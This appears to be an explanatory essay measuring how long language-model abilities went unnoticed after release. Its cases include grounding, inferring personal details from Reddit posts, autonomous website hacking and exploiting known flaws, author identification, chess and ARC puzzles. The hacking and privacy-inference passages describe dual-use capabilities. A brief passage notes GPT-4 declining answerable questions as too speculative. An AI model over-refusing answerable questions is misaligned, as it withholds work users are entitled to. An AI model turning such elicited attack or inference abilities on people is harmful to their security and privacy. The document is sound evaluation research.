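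In October, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) avoided coordinates in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V*. They used separate image-segmentation software to divide each picture into regions and printed a number on every region. GPT-4V could then identify an object, such as "the laptop behind the beer bottle", by giving its number. Its accuracy rose from 25.7% to 86.4% on RefCOCOg, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes.

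The segmentation software explains part of the result, because GPT-4V no longer had to draw the boundary itself. But the numbered marks were not enough on their own, since two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, could not make much use of them when Yang and colleagues tried some examples. GPT-4V evidently could relate a phrase to a place in the picture, but this had gone unseen because the original test required the answer as coordinates.

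The sample had only 100 images and 177 objects because the researchers had to submit every image by hand through the ChatGPT website. Still, a gain of 60 points is far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The claim that GPT-4V beat specialist systems on this test is weaker, because the best of them scored 86.1% on the full dataset rather than on this sample.

Anthropic released Claude 2.1 in November 2023 and reported in December that adding one sentence to the prompt made the model much better at retrieving information from long documents.

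### Abilities that nobody had tested

#### Personal details from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, October 2023) showed that GPT-4 could work out personal facts about people from their online comments. In one example, the writer complained about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, a city known for this traffic manoeuvre.

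Other researchers had mentioned the danger that language models could infer personal details from people's writing, but Staab and colleagues knew of no earlier study of it and had to build their own test. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labelling them for eight attributes, including age, sex, location, occupation and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and least accurate on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human labellers.

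These percentages measure agreement with the researchers' labels, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The labels seem good, though. Two people labelled about a quarter of the data, and they agreed on 90% of the attributes both were reasonably sure of. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the labels they agreed on. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, because when given the beginning of a comment from the dataset, they almost never reproduced the rest.

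GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time after commercial software had deleted the place names and other identifying details it detected, down from 86% before.

The prompt simply asked for three guesses and the reasoning behind them. It needed no worked examples, tools or voting, so anyone could have used it on the day of release. But no one had yet asked the question or put together a set of labelled profiles to score the answers against.

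Staab and colleagues used the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI labelled 0613, for 13 June 2023. The lag is therefore four months, rather than the seven months counted from March. The researchers told OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google about the result before publishing it.

#### Attacks on websites and software

In February 2024, Fang and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* that GPT-4 could break into test websites without being told their vulnerabilities. Their scaffold let it operate a web browser, read reference documents and keep track of its earlier actions. GPT-4 exploited 11 of 15 vulnerabilities, while GPT-3.5 exploited one in the same kind of scaffold.

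GPT-4's 73.3% success rate counts a vulnerability as solved if any of five attempts worked, so it doesn't show how reliably a single attempt succeeded. The result also depended on the scaffold. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, notes that performance dropped sharply when the agent had no documents or no detailed prompt. A tester who asked GPT-4 in a chat window to attack a site would have learned little about what the model could do with tools.

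A follow-up that April, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), tested agents on real, publicly known software flaws instead of test sites. It notes that earlier work on autonomous hacking had used only toy exercises. According to *Agentic AI Security*, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given their public descriptions.

The lags are 11 months for hacking websites and 13 months for exploiting known flaws, counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Both are upper limits, because the papers may have used a later version of GPT-4. If they used the June version, the lags are eight and ten months. The two results are also closely related, so treating them as independent discoveries would give hacking too much weight.

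#### Regression from examples in the prompt

In *From Words to Numbers* (April 2024), Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues tested whether language models could do regression without training. They put 50 examples in the prompt, each with input numbers and the resulting output, and asked the model for the output of a 51st. They repeated this with 100 randomly generated datasets for each type of problem.

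In one type of problem, only one of three inputs affected the output. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for ordinary linear regression, which suits this problem perfectly. GPT-4's average error was 2.26, and two standard machine-learning methods, gradient boosting and random forests, had average errors of 2.58 and 5.32. The researchers did not tune those methods, which favours the language models somewhat, but the researchers did not tune their prompt either.

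Memorised answers can't explain these results, because the data were new. The models might still have recognised some well-known formulas for testing regression methods, so Vacareanu and colleagues invented their own. On one of these, a rising line with waves in it, eight of the ten best methods were language models, and Claude 3 Opus came first. The models did worse on data generated by small random neural networks.

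Anthropic had released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024, so the lag was five weeks. This entry is less surprising than the others in its group because earlier regression and forecasting results with GPT-3 models gave researchers good reason to try a strong new model, even though Claude 3 Opus itself was untested.

### Recognising an author from a short passage

The ability that went unnoticed the longest was first discovered by accident. Within about a year of GPT-4's release, a few people with access to its base model reported that it could identify them. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, was using it for help with a draft. He had it simulate a conversation about the text, and the simulated assistant repeatedly attributed the text to him. A programmer gave the model two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds of continuation it produced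 a link to the place where she kept her drafts. The link contained her name.

These stories suggest an ability but don't measure it, since nobody counted how often the model named the wrong person. Only selected users had access to the GPT-4 base model, and the reports don't have exact dates, so the lag for GPT-4 is unknown.

The start date is firmer for Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published its weights, including the base model's, in July 2024. In early 2026, *The many masks LLMs wear*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, described a small test of that base model. The writer gave the model 143 words from a recent article by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, and it identified him as the author.

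Lee wrote the article after Meta had released the model, so the model could not have memorised it. It must have identified him from his style, his subject or both. The subject may have helped a lot, since a limited number of journalists write regularly about AI for a general audience. The test also covered only one passage by one author. When the writer asked the model to continue the article, it imitated Lee poorly, so recognising an author's writing and reproducing it are separate abilities.

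The lag from release to this test is about 19 months. The field for the first measured result is blank. Because the weights are public, a researcher could still fill it by giving the model passages by many authors, all written after July 2024, and counting how many authors it names correctly and incorrectly.

#### Why chat tuning can hide it

Knowing who wrote a text makes it easier to predict which words, opinions and topics will come next. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up clues to authorship, even though nobody sets that as a task. When a base model continues a draft, its guess about the author can appear unprompted in the text, as a signature, a link or a remark by a simulated character.

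Chat tuning changes what the model does with the same passage by training it to play a single character, a helpful assistant who responds to the user. If someone pastes in a draft and asks for comments, the assistant comments on the draft rather than continuing it as the user, so it has no reason to produce the user's name.

Tuning can also discourage a model from guessing. Developers train chat models not to make claims without good evidence, because such claims are often false. Naming a stranger from two paragraphs of text looks much like that kind of mistake. GPT-4 often declined questions as too speculative, even when it could have answered them correctly. A tester who asked a chat model to name a passage's author and got a polite refusal might have recorded the ability as absent.

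The personal-attributes experiment suggests that the effect has limits. Staab and colleagues asked the chat-tuned GPT-4 directly for guesses about the writer, and its guesses were highly accurate. Refusals were rare across all the models they tested, and Google's models refused most often, at 10.7% of the prompts. Chat tuning had not removed the ability to draw conclusions about a writer, at least about age, sex and location. The more important obstacle to noticing this ability was probably that most tests give a chat model a defined task and mark the answer, and few of those tasks concerned the person who wrote the prompt.

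Others have since noticed the ability in chat assistants. The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in the title of a 2026 article, listed in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, that AI can identify her from only 150 words.

### Which kind took longer?

| Ability | Kind | Model and release | Method | Before | After | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding described objects in pictures | Under-scored | GPT-4V, September 2023 | Numbered image regions | 25.7% | 86.4% | About 3 weeks |
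| Competition mathematics | Under-scored | GPT-4 Code Interpreter, spring to July 2023 | Self-checking code and voting | 69.7% | 84.3% | 1 to 5 months |
| Medical exam questions | Under-scored | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | Selected examples, written reasoning and voting | 81.4% | 90.2% | At most 8 months |
| Numerical regression | Untested | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 50 examples in the prompt | None | Average error 0.14 | 5 weeks |
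| Personal details from posts | Untested | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Direct request for guesses | None | 85.5% | 4 months |
| Attacking test websites | Untested | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | Scaffold with browser and documents | None | 11 of 15 | At most 11 months |
| Exploiting known software flaws | Untested | GPT-4, version unconfirmed | Scaffold and description of the flaw | None | 87% | At most 13 months |
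| Recognising an author | Untested | Llama 3.1 405B base, July 2024 | Short passage given to the base model | None | One success | About 19 months, to a showing |

All three under-scored abilities came to light within eight months, while three of the five untested ones may have taken 11 months or more. This difference is only suggestive, because there are so few cases and some of the lags are uncertain. The two hacking lags would be shorter if the experiments used a later version of GPT-4, and the longest lag is based on a single informal test.

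A plausible reason for the pattern is that a low published score gives other researchers a ready-made test and a number to beat. Yang and colleagues could take an existing dataset, add numbered regions and see within days whether the score went up. When an ability is untested, someone must first think to look for it and then often build the test, as Staab and colleagues did with 112 hours of labelling.

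GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning is a counterexample, because researchers took about twenty months to measure it even though OpenAI had published a low arithmetic score to beat. But few people had access to GPT-3 at first. By 2023, written reasoning and voting were standard tools, and researchers could apply them to a new model as soon as they got access. Chess also doesn't fit the division between abilities found quickly and abilities found slowly, since people discovered it within a day in one model and after months in others.

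The lag also depends on how old the model was when it was tested. Vacareanu and colleagues tested 12 language models at once. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, also beat random forests and gradient boosting on one type of problem when it was four months old. Claude 3 Opus was five weeks old. The same experiment therefore gives Mixtral a lag more than three times as long as Claude's, although its ability was no harder to find. Lags also differ between models in the personal-attributes study, where Llama 2 70B matched 66% of the labels. At that level of success, its lag is under three months, compared with four for GPT-4.

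The real gap between the two kinds is probably larger than the table shows, because some cases are missing. If an ability has a low score, people know the test exists and may return to it with better methods. An ability that nobody has thought to test does not appear in the literature until somebody finds it, so the untested abilities that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing from any list made today.

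## Why was chess found within a day in one model and after months in others?

Chess allows an unusually direct comparison because people tried it on several OpenAI models. One played well on the day of its release in September 2023. The models that OpenAI offered only as chat assistants seemed very bad at chess at first, and people got good play from them only months later, if at all.

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. A player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *S* can expect to score, on average,

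*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*S* − *R*)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Testers can therefore work backwards from a model's score against opponents of known strength. Most of them used Stockfish, a free chess program that no human can beat at full strength but that also has weaker settings. The ratings of those settings are only estimates, and playing sites calculate ratings differently, so a gap of 50 points between two reports means little.

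### From "cannot play" to 1800

ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and by February 2023 people on YouTube were laughing at its illegal chess moves. GPT-4 did not seem much better. Acher, who later wrote *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), posted examples of its failures on 16 March 2023, two days after its release.

One user got much better results from GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT by sending the full list of moves at every turn and asking only for the next one. The model played 19 games on Chess.com, winning 11, losing six and drawing two, for a rating of 1402. The user treated any illegal move as a resignation. Readers objected that the model knew more opening theory than its opponents, which probably inflated its rating. The report also mentions two failed games with GPT-4, which was released on 14 March 2023, so it appeared at least three and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.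 OpenAI had since updated the model, however, and the version tested may have been newer.

*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post from before September 2023, describes a similar prompt that also repeated the whole game each turn. With it, GPT-3.5 played at a rating of roughly 1000 and played legally for the first 20 to 30 moves. Without it, the model could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and by move 14 in another.

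On 11 August 2023, Boris Power of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the chess rating was "around 1800" and that he thought nothing had been published. Readers took him to mean GPT-4. He gave no games or method, so his remark does not count as a public demonstration. But OpenAI evidently knew more about its models' chess than outsiders did.

Less than four weeks later, on 6 September, Grant Slatton (2023) announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had hoped to build a bot rated about 1000. He had given GPT-4 long instructions, described the board and let it reason step by step, but it still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

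On Monday 18 September, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continued a text instead of holding a conversation. OpenAI described it as similar in ability to the GPT-3 generation. Before midnight, twelve days after his earlier verdict, Slatton reported that it played chess at a rating of about 1800. It beat a Stockfish setting rated about 1700, lost respectably to one rated about 2000 and never attempted an illegal move.

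OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but its ability to play chess well wasn't discovered until that November. The blogger Dynomight ran 13 language models against Stockfish's lowest setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well, while the others played poorly. About a week later, Dynomight had GPT-4o playing almost as well, according to Willison's *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024). The most helpful changes to the prompt were adding three examples of a position with a valid reply and telling the model to repeat all the moves so far before giving the next one.

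### How well did the models play?

Slatton's first report rested on a few games, with Stockfish's moves typed in by hand. Others soon automated the test.

Carlini connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to the chess site Lichess (*Playing chess with large language models*, 2023). By 22 September he had played a few dozen games against it and seen thousands of moves, none illegal. He also gave it several thousand puzzles, each with the full game that led to the position. It solved at least one very hard puzzle and failed some trivial ones. Adam Karvonen had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and put its rating at about 1800. Rauno, in *[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, notes that many of GPT-4's losses in Karvonen's tests came from illegal moves.

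Acher ran the broadest comparison, with four OpenAI models and a budget of $100.

| Tester | Model | Games | Opponent | Illegal output | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | A few dozen | People | None in thousands of moves | Not estimated |
| Karvonen | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 180 | Stockfish, GPT-4 | 0.3% of about 8,000 moves | About 1800 |
| Acher | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 439 | Stockfish | 16% of games, 0.3% of moves | 1696 |
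| Acher | GPT-4 (chat) | 94 | Stockfish | 32% of games, 0.66% of moves | 1305 |
| Acher | gpt-3.5-turbo (chat) | 30 | Stockfish | 93% of games | Too few legal games |
| Acher | text-davinci-003 | 73 | Stockfish, random mover | 99% of games | Not estimated |

Acher's ratings in the table count every game with an illegal output as a loss. Without those games, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating rises to 1743 and GPT-4's to 1371. Acher's best estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is 1750, give or take 50.

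Most of the difference between the 16% and Carlini's zero comes from how illegal moves were counted. In 53 of the 70 games concerned, the model wrote all or part of "1-0", the notation for a win by White, instead of a move. It was nearly always playing Black, and in 44 of the 48 such positions that Acher analysed, White was clearly winning or had a forced mate. Other outputs were the start of a written comment, or a pawn promotion that did not name the new piece. Only six games, or 1.4% of all games, contained a properly written move that broke the rules.

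Memorised games cannot explain much of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability. When Acher began 73 games with ten random moves, producing positions that hardly anyone would have reached before, the model made an illegal move in only two of them.

### Why a list of moves works better than a conversation

Chess players record games in Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A PGN file is plain text. It begins with a few lines in square brackets that give the players' names, their ratings and the result, and then lists the moves as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" and so on. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) had already pointed out that plain text is an advantage for training language models on chess. The internet has huge numbers of these files.

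A model that predicts the next piece of text can play chess from this notation without being told to. The user supplies the header and the moves so far, and the most likely continuation is another move. PGN does not show the board, so the model must track where the pieces are to predict that move well. Most recorded games are good ones, so a likely move is usually decent.

The model does not always play the best move, however. Carlini opened one game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king, which is a terrible move but a common one among people who play this opening for fun.

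A chat interface breaks up the PGN text that lets the model play chess. The moves arrive in separate messages, surrounded by instructions and speaker markers, and the chat model has learned to answer with explanations. When Acher gave the chat models the bare PGN text, they tended to write commentary instead of a move. Acher then gave them a role and sent the moves one message at a time, which at least produced games. Another user advised Slatton to leave out descriptions and reasoning and stay close to a plain list of moves.

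The opposite had helped GPT-3 with arithmetic, where asking for more text raised the scores. A tester who knew the standard elicitation methods of 2023 would have tried longer prompts first, as Slatton did with GPT-4, and moved further from the format that worked.

The successful chat prompts all gave the model the full list of moves again. The Chess.com player sent the complete game every time, and Dynomight had GPT-4o write it out. Other researchers fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo on chess and got much better play when they put the game in a single block than when they split it into alternating messages. A player had already described Dynomight's method in the comments on *A chess game against GPT-4*, a 2023 forum post. This player had the chat model reproduce the game history at each turn and reported never having to abandon a game, while another player had completed only about one game in 40.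 Anyone who remembered that comment could have tried the method on GPT-4o the day it was released.

### Chat tuning or training data?

Slatton thought chat tuning had made the models worse at chess. Acher went further and called the gap between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a GPT model worse at a well-defined task.

The comparison is only weak evidence that tuning removed the skill. The two models have different weights and perhaps different training data, as Acher acknowledges, and they received the moves in different formats. Carlini describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as instruction-tuned too, so tuning does not by itself remove the skill. GPT-4o recovered most of the skill when given a better prompt, without any change to its weights, so in that model the chat format had mainly hidden the ability. Tuning may still have done some damage,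 because GPT-4o is newer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct but only nearly matched it.

The rival explanation is that OpenAI's training data contained many good games. The company confirmed part of this in December 2023, when an appendix to its paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* stated that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The appendix also reported that base models from the GPT-4 family could pick the right first move in chess puzzles without further training, and that larger models did so more often.

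There is indirect evidence that other OpenAI models were trained on chess games. The forum post *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess* reports that about 4% of the texts sampled without a prompt from davinci-002, a base model unrelated to the text-davinci-002 of 2022, were chess games, as were 1% of those from the smaller babbage-002. If the samples reflect the training data, chess games made up a noticeable share of the documents but a smaller share of the words, because game records are short. Karvonen, writing as karvonenadam, guesses that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a collection of strong games like GPT-4's, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this.

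Training data best explains why OpenAI's models could play chess when other companies' models could not. In November 2024 Willison knew of no model from another developer with any talent for chess, and Rauno points out that Dynomight found no comparable gap between base and chat models in other families. One reader objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions instead of a text to continue, which may have hidden a gap. Training data may also explain why text-davinci-003 made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games even though it didn't use the chat format. The chat format explains why GPT-4o looked so much worse at chess than an older, cheaper OpenAI model until somebody changed the prompt.

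### Did the model call a chess engine?

Some people doubted that the model was choosing the moves. KDnuggets' *Does ChatGPT Have The Potential To Become A New Chess Super Grandmaster?* describes how a colleague recommended parrotchess.com, a site for playing against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The writer, a former junior champion, decided that the colleague had been fooled and that the site ran an ordinary chess engine. A year later, commenters in crescit_eundo's Hacker News thread on *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* suspected OpenAI of passing the moves to an engine.

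The mistakes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made are evidence that it was not using a chess engine. It occasionally moved a pinned piece or jumped a queen over another piece, which an engine would not do because it works from the position on the board. It also replied with the opening words of a comment, which would appear in a continuation of an annotated game but not in an engine's output.

Carlini found a still clearer case. PGN writes kingside castling as "O-O" and queenside castling as "O-O-O". When his colleague castled kingside, the model output "-O". This is a sensible continuation of the text, since it turns the move into queenside castling, but it is meaningless as a chess engine's reply for Black.

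His best test used puzzles in which he replaced the real game with a legal but absurd sequence of moves leading to the same position. The model solved only half as many puzzles this way as it did with the real games. A chess engine would have done equally well both times, because the position had not changed. In Acher's games, the model's strength also fell from about 1740 to 1520 when the sampling temperature went from 0 to 0.8.

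OpenAI may still have given chess special attention during training. One early theory was based on a chess test that someone had added to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months before the release. Even if OpenAI did train for that test, the ability was in the weights on release day, so the lag before anyone noticed it is the same.

### What the negative reports did to the dates

Before September 2023, many people confidently stated that language models could not play chess. In a Stanford student report, Jiang called them poor game-playing agents. A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* described the board to GPT-4, had it draw the position as well, and concluded that no clever prompt would fix the problem. These critics were right about the prompts they tried but generalized too far about the models, as Marcus and Davis did in many of their tests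 of GPT-3.

Such a verdict can delay discovery by making further attempts look pointless, and can lead people to dismiss a true report, as the KDnuggets writer did. But Slatton and Dynomight each published a negative result and overturned it themselves within two weeks, because they kept trying. Delay is more likely among readers who treat the result as settled. Even in 2025, after Dynomight's result, PC Gamer's *ChatGPT asked to play an Atari 2600 at chess* spread the story of a chatbot beaten by a console game from the 1970s. *Playing chess with GPT* replied that the model needed the current position at every turn.

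A record that a model lacks an ability should therefore name the interface and the prompt format. Acher found that GPT-4 made illegal moves in a third of games when it received the moves as separate chat messages. Recording this as "GPT-4 cannot play chess" would turn a result about one format into a claim about the weights.

| Model and release | Interface | First public showing of competent play | Lag |
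|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, November 2022 | Chat | 1402 on Chess.com, mid-March 2023 or later | At least 3.5 months from launch; exact version uncertain |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Chat | Not shown at 1800; 1305 in Acher's tests | Open |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | Text completion | About 1800, 18 September 2023 | Less than a day |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Chat | Close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, November 2024 | At most 6 months |

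GPT-4o's lag would be about three and a half months if Dynomight used the August 2024 version. Either way, it is far longer than the lag for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The interface explains much of the difference, as it probably does for author identification in base models. OpenAI never gave the public access to GPT-4's base model, so outsiders could not run the obvious test on it.

Chess was also found within a day partly because people had started looking for it long before the model was released. By 18 September 2023, they had been trying to get OpenAI's models to play chess for at least seven months. Slatton had tested GPT-4 earlier that month, another user had already worked out the PGN prompt, and an OpenAI employee had said publicly that a rating of 1800 was achievable.

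## Was the ability there at release, or did a later method add it?

The prompts that got OpenAI's models to play chess well contained little more than the moves of the game, so the skill must already have been in the weights. Other cases are harder to judge. GPT-4 used a browser and reference documents to attack websites, and its best score in competition mathematics came from a vote among 16 solutions.

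One view is that anything people can get a fixed set of weights to do was possible on the day of release, because the weights have not changed and a later method can only reveal what was already there. The opposing view is that the method can supply part of the ability. Search software may discard thousands of wrong answers, a calculator may do the arithmetic, and hand-written examples may teach the model how to approach the problem. If the method supplies most of the ability, we can learn from the date of the result when somebody invented the method, but very little about how long the model's ability went unnoticed.

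Under the rule from the password experiments, a reasonable prompt must not itself supply the ability. That rule does not settle whether the ability was there at release when a later method makes 8,000 attempts and uses a program to pick the best one.

### GPT-4o and the ARC puzzles

The argument became heated over ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows at least two pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, perhaps by completing a pattern or counting shapes. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. Paid online participants gave the right answer about 84% of the time on 40 of the easier puzzles.

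GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, did badly on the puzzles when given a plain prompt. ARC Prize, which runs a competition on the puzzles, tested it and reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that it solved 9% of the public test puzzles and 5% of the "semi-private" ones, a set of 100 unpublished puzzles for checking systems that use commercial models.

On 17 June 2024, about five weeks after the model's release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had also led the password experiments, reported 50% on the public test puzzles with GPT-4o. Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, describes his method roughly as follows:

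1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and in several text formats, including lists of the differences between grids. The prompt also contains hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning and runs to about 30,000 tokens.
2. GPT-4o reasons about the rule and writes a Python program that carries it out. The software repeats this about 5,000 times.
3. The software selects the 12 most promising programs and shows GPT-4o where their output differs from the correct grids. GPT-4o writes about 3,000 revised versions.
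4. The programs that reproduce all the example pairs vote on the answer for the new grid, and the method submits the three most popular answers.

A short calculation shows why this helps so much. If the model writes a correct program with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct program in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* at one in a thousand, a single attempt almost always fails, but 2,048 attempts include at least one correct program 87% of the time. The method must still recognise a correct program, which it does by testing each one on the puzzle's example pairs, where wrong programs usually fail. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out that a program can reproduce every example and still give the wrong answer for the new grid, which is one reason for the vote.

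#### What each step added

The number of programs mattered a great deal. With about 128 programs per puzzle, the method solved 26% of a held-out group of training puzzles, which are easier than the test puzzles. The full method, which generated more programs and also revised them, solved 71% of a sample of 100 training puzzles. This gap overstates the effect of sampling alone because of the revisions and because the two groups of puzzles may have differed.

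ARC Prize reports that Greenblatt's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), estimates that an approach like his would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%. Starting from 43% with 2,048 programs, that is a gain of 42 points over nearly 16 doublings, or 2.7 points per doubling.

The same report attributes a further improvement to the revision step but gives no separate figure for it. Greenblatt said he spent much of his time on the prompts and how they represented the grids, and that the result would have been much worse without this work.

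The 50% needs some correction. It came from a random sample of 100 public puzzles, with a standard error of five points. When Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris announced it as far above the previous record of 34%, he was comparing it with a score on a different, private set of puzzles. ARC Prize later recorded 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones, and reports that the 43% used 2,048 programs. Going from 8,000 programs to 2,048 removes two doublings, which would lower the score by about five points on the estimate above. Sampling error could easily explain the rest of the gap, and the competition allows only two answers per puzzle, while Greenblatt had used three.

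| Model | Method | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Greenblatt's program search | 43% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Plain prompt | 14% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Berman's evolutionary search | 53.6% | 58.5% |

### Did GPT-4o solve the puzzles, or did the search?

Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, give much of the credit to the search. Their best evidence is that in 2020 several programs together, none using a language model, solved nearly half of the puzzles by trying large numbers of combinations of hand-chosen grid operations. If blind search can get that far, a score of 43% is weak evidence that GPT-4o can work out new rules.

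Chollet thinks the search is necessary because a language model works like a database of small programs memorised in training. A prompt retrieves the program that fits best, and the model fails when the problem is even slightly unfamiliar. On this account, GPT-4o supplies pieces of familiar code, and the search handles the novelty by trying thousands of combinations. Knoop and Chollet observe that people consider a couple of possible rules and check them. Mitchell compares the method to a chess computer that looks ahead through huge numbers of positions, whereas a strong human player understands the position and searches much less.

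Greenblatt replied in online discussions that he and GPT-4o each deserved some of the credit. He expected the method to fail almost completely with GPT-2 or GPT-3, which could barely write programs, and expected a smaller drop in performance with a model only somewhat weaker than GPT-4o. He described his work on the prompt as teaching GPT-4o and making the grids easier for it to see. People also need teaching and eyesight to solve such puzzles, and they still get credit for solving them. But he agreed with the critics that heavy elicitation on ARC-AGI might produce gains that do not carry over to more realistic tasks.

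GPT-4o's score falls to 5% without the search, and it would probably fall to near zero without a capable model. Because the result needs both, removing either one makes it look responsible for nearly all of the score. Such tests therefore can't settle whether the ability was there at release or the search added it.

The comparison with 2020 is more informative, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o contributed little. The 2020 programs searched among operations that people had designed for these puzzles. Python is a general-purpose language, and a blind search through Python programs would hardly ever find a correct one. GPT-4o made the search feasible by producing correct programs often enough for a few thousand attempts to include one. So GPT-4o had a relevant ability in May 2024, but it was much less reliable than "solves half of the ARC puzzles" suggests.

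The case record should therefore state that the 43% score on the semi-private puzzles was reached with 2,048 programs per puzzle and an automatic check. Both those who think the ability was there at release and those who think a later method added it could accept that entry. ARC Prize similarly argues that a single score has no objective meaning if a system can use a variable amount of computing power.

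### Berman's result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Jeremy Berman read Greenblatt's account and wondered whether the best models already had the understanding to solve the puzzles and only needed enough prodding. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his search, which used at most 500 programs per puzzle but still raised the record on the semi-private puzzles to 53.6%.

Berman's software ranks the programs by how many example grids they get exactly right, then by how many cells they get right in the others. Claude revises the best programs, the software ranks the new versions, and the process repeats for up to four generations. The surviving programs may all solve the same two examples and fail on a third, so Berman put several programs into some of the prompts, including, for each example, at least one program that solved it, if any did.

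Berman compared 200 independent attempts with four generations of 50 attempts on 60 training puzzles. The independent attempts solved 42 puzzles, and the four generations solved 45. That difference could easily be chance, so it is only weak evidence for revising in generations. Most of the success came from having Claude write many programs and checking them.

An individual could afford the search. The leaderboard's rules allowed $10,000 in model fees for 500 puzzles, or $20 per puzzle. By contrast, *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that reaching 85% with Greenblatt's method would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles, or tens of thousands per puzzle.

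The lag for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is uncertain because Anthropic used that name for two sets of weights, released in June and October 2024. Berman announced his result on 6 December and said he had used the latest version. The lag is about six weeks if he meant the October model, and five and a half months if his runs used the June one. ARC Prize had published Claude's 14% score by September, before the October version existed, so some of the rise to 53.6% may come from better weights.

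### The same puzzles with and without training

An experiment on open models separates search from training more cleanly. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, started with models that solved 1–2% of the public test puzzles. They sampled 3,000 programs per puzzle, made 3,000 revisions and took a weighted vote. Scores rose to 14–26%, depending on the model, with no change to the models' weights.

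They next trained the models on programs from their own searches. Even a failed program was useful, because it correctly solves a different puzzle whose answers are the grids it produces. Four rounds of this training added another 10 to 19 points. Further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added three to five more, and the best system reached 52%.

Pourcel and colleagues conclude that training took the models past a ceiling that search alone could not break. Someone who holds the first view could reply that the training used no human-written solutions, so the models must already have had what they needed. The password experiments showed that training can easily restore an ability known to be there, but nobody had hidden an ability in these models, and we can't tell from the scores whether training uncovered an existing ability or created a new one. The strict rule avoids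 this problem when measuring a discovery lag, because it counts results up to 26% as the original models' and anything higher as the work of new models.

### How large are such gains?

Puzzle scores, exam scores and success rates at hacking are difficult to compare with one another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in December 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the extra training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. The calculation has four steps:

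1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C* and measure its performance without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute *C*, but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide, so that the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

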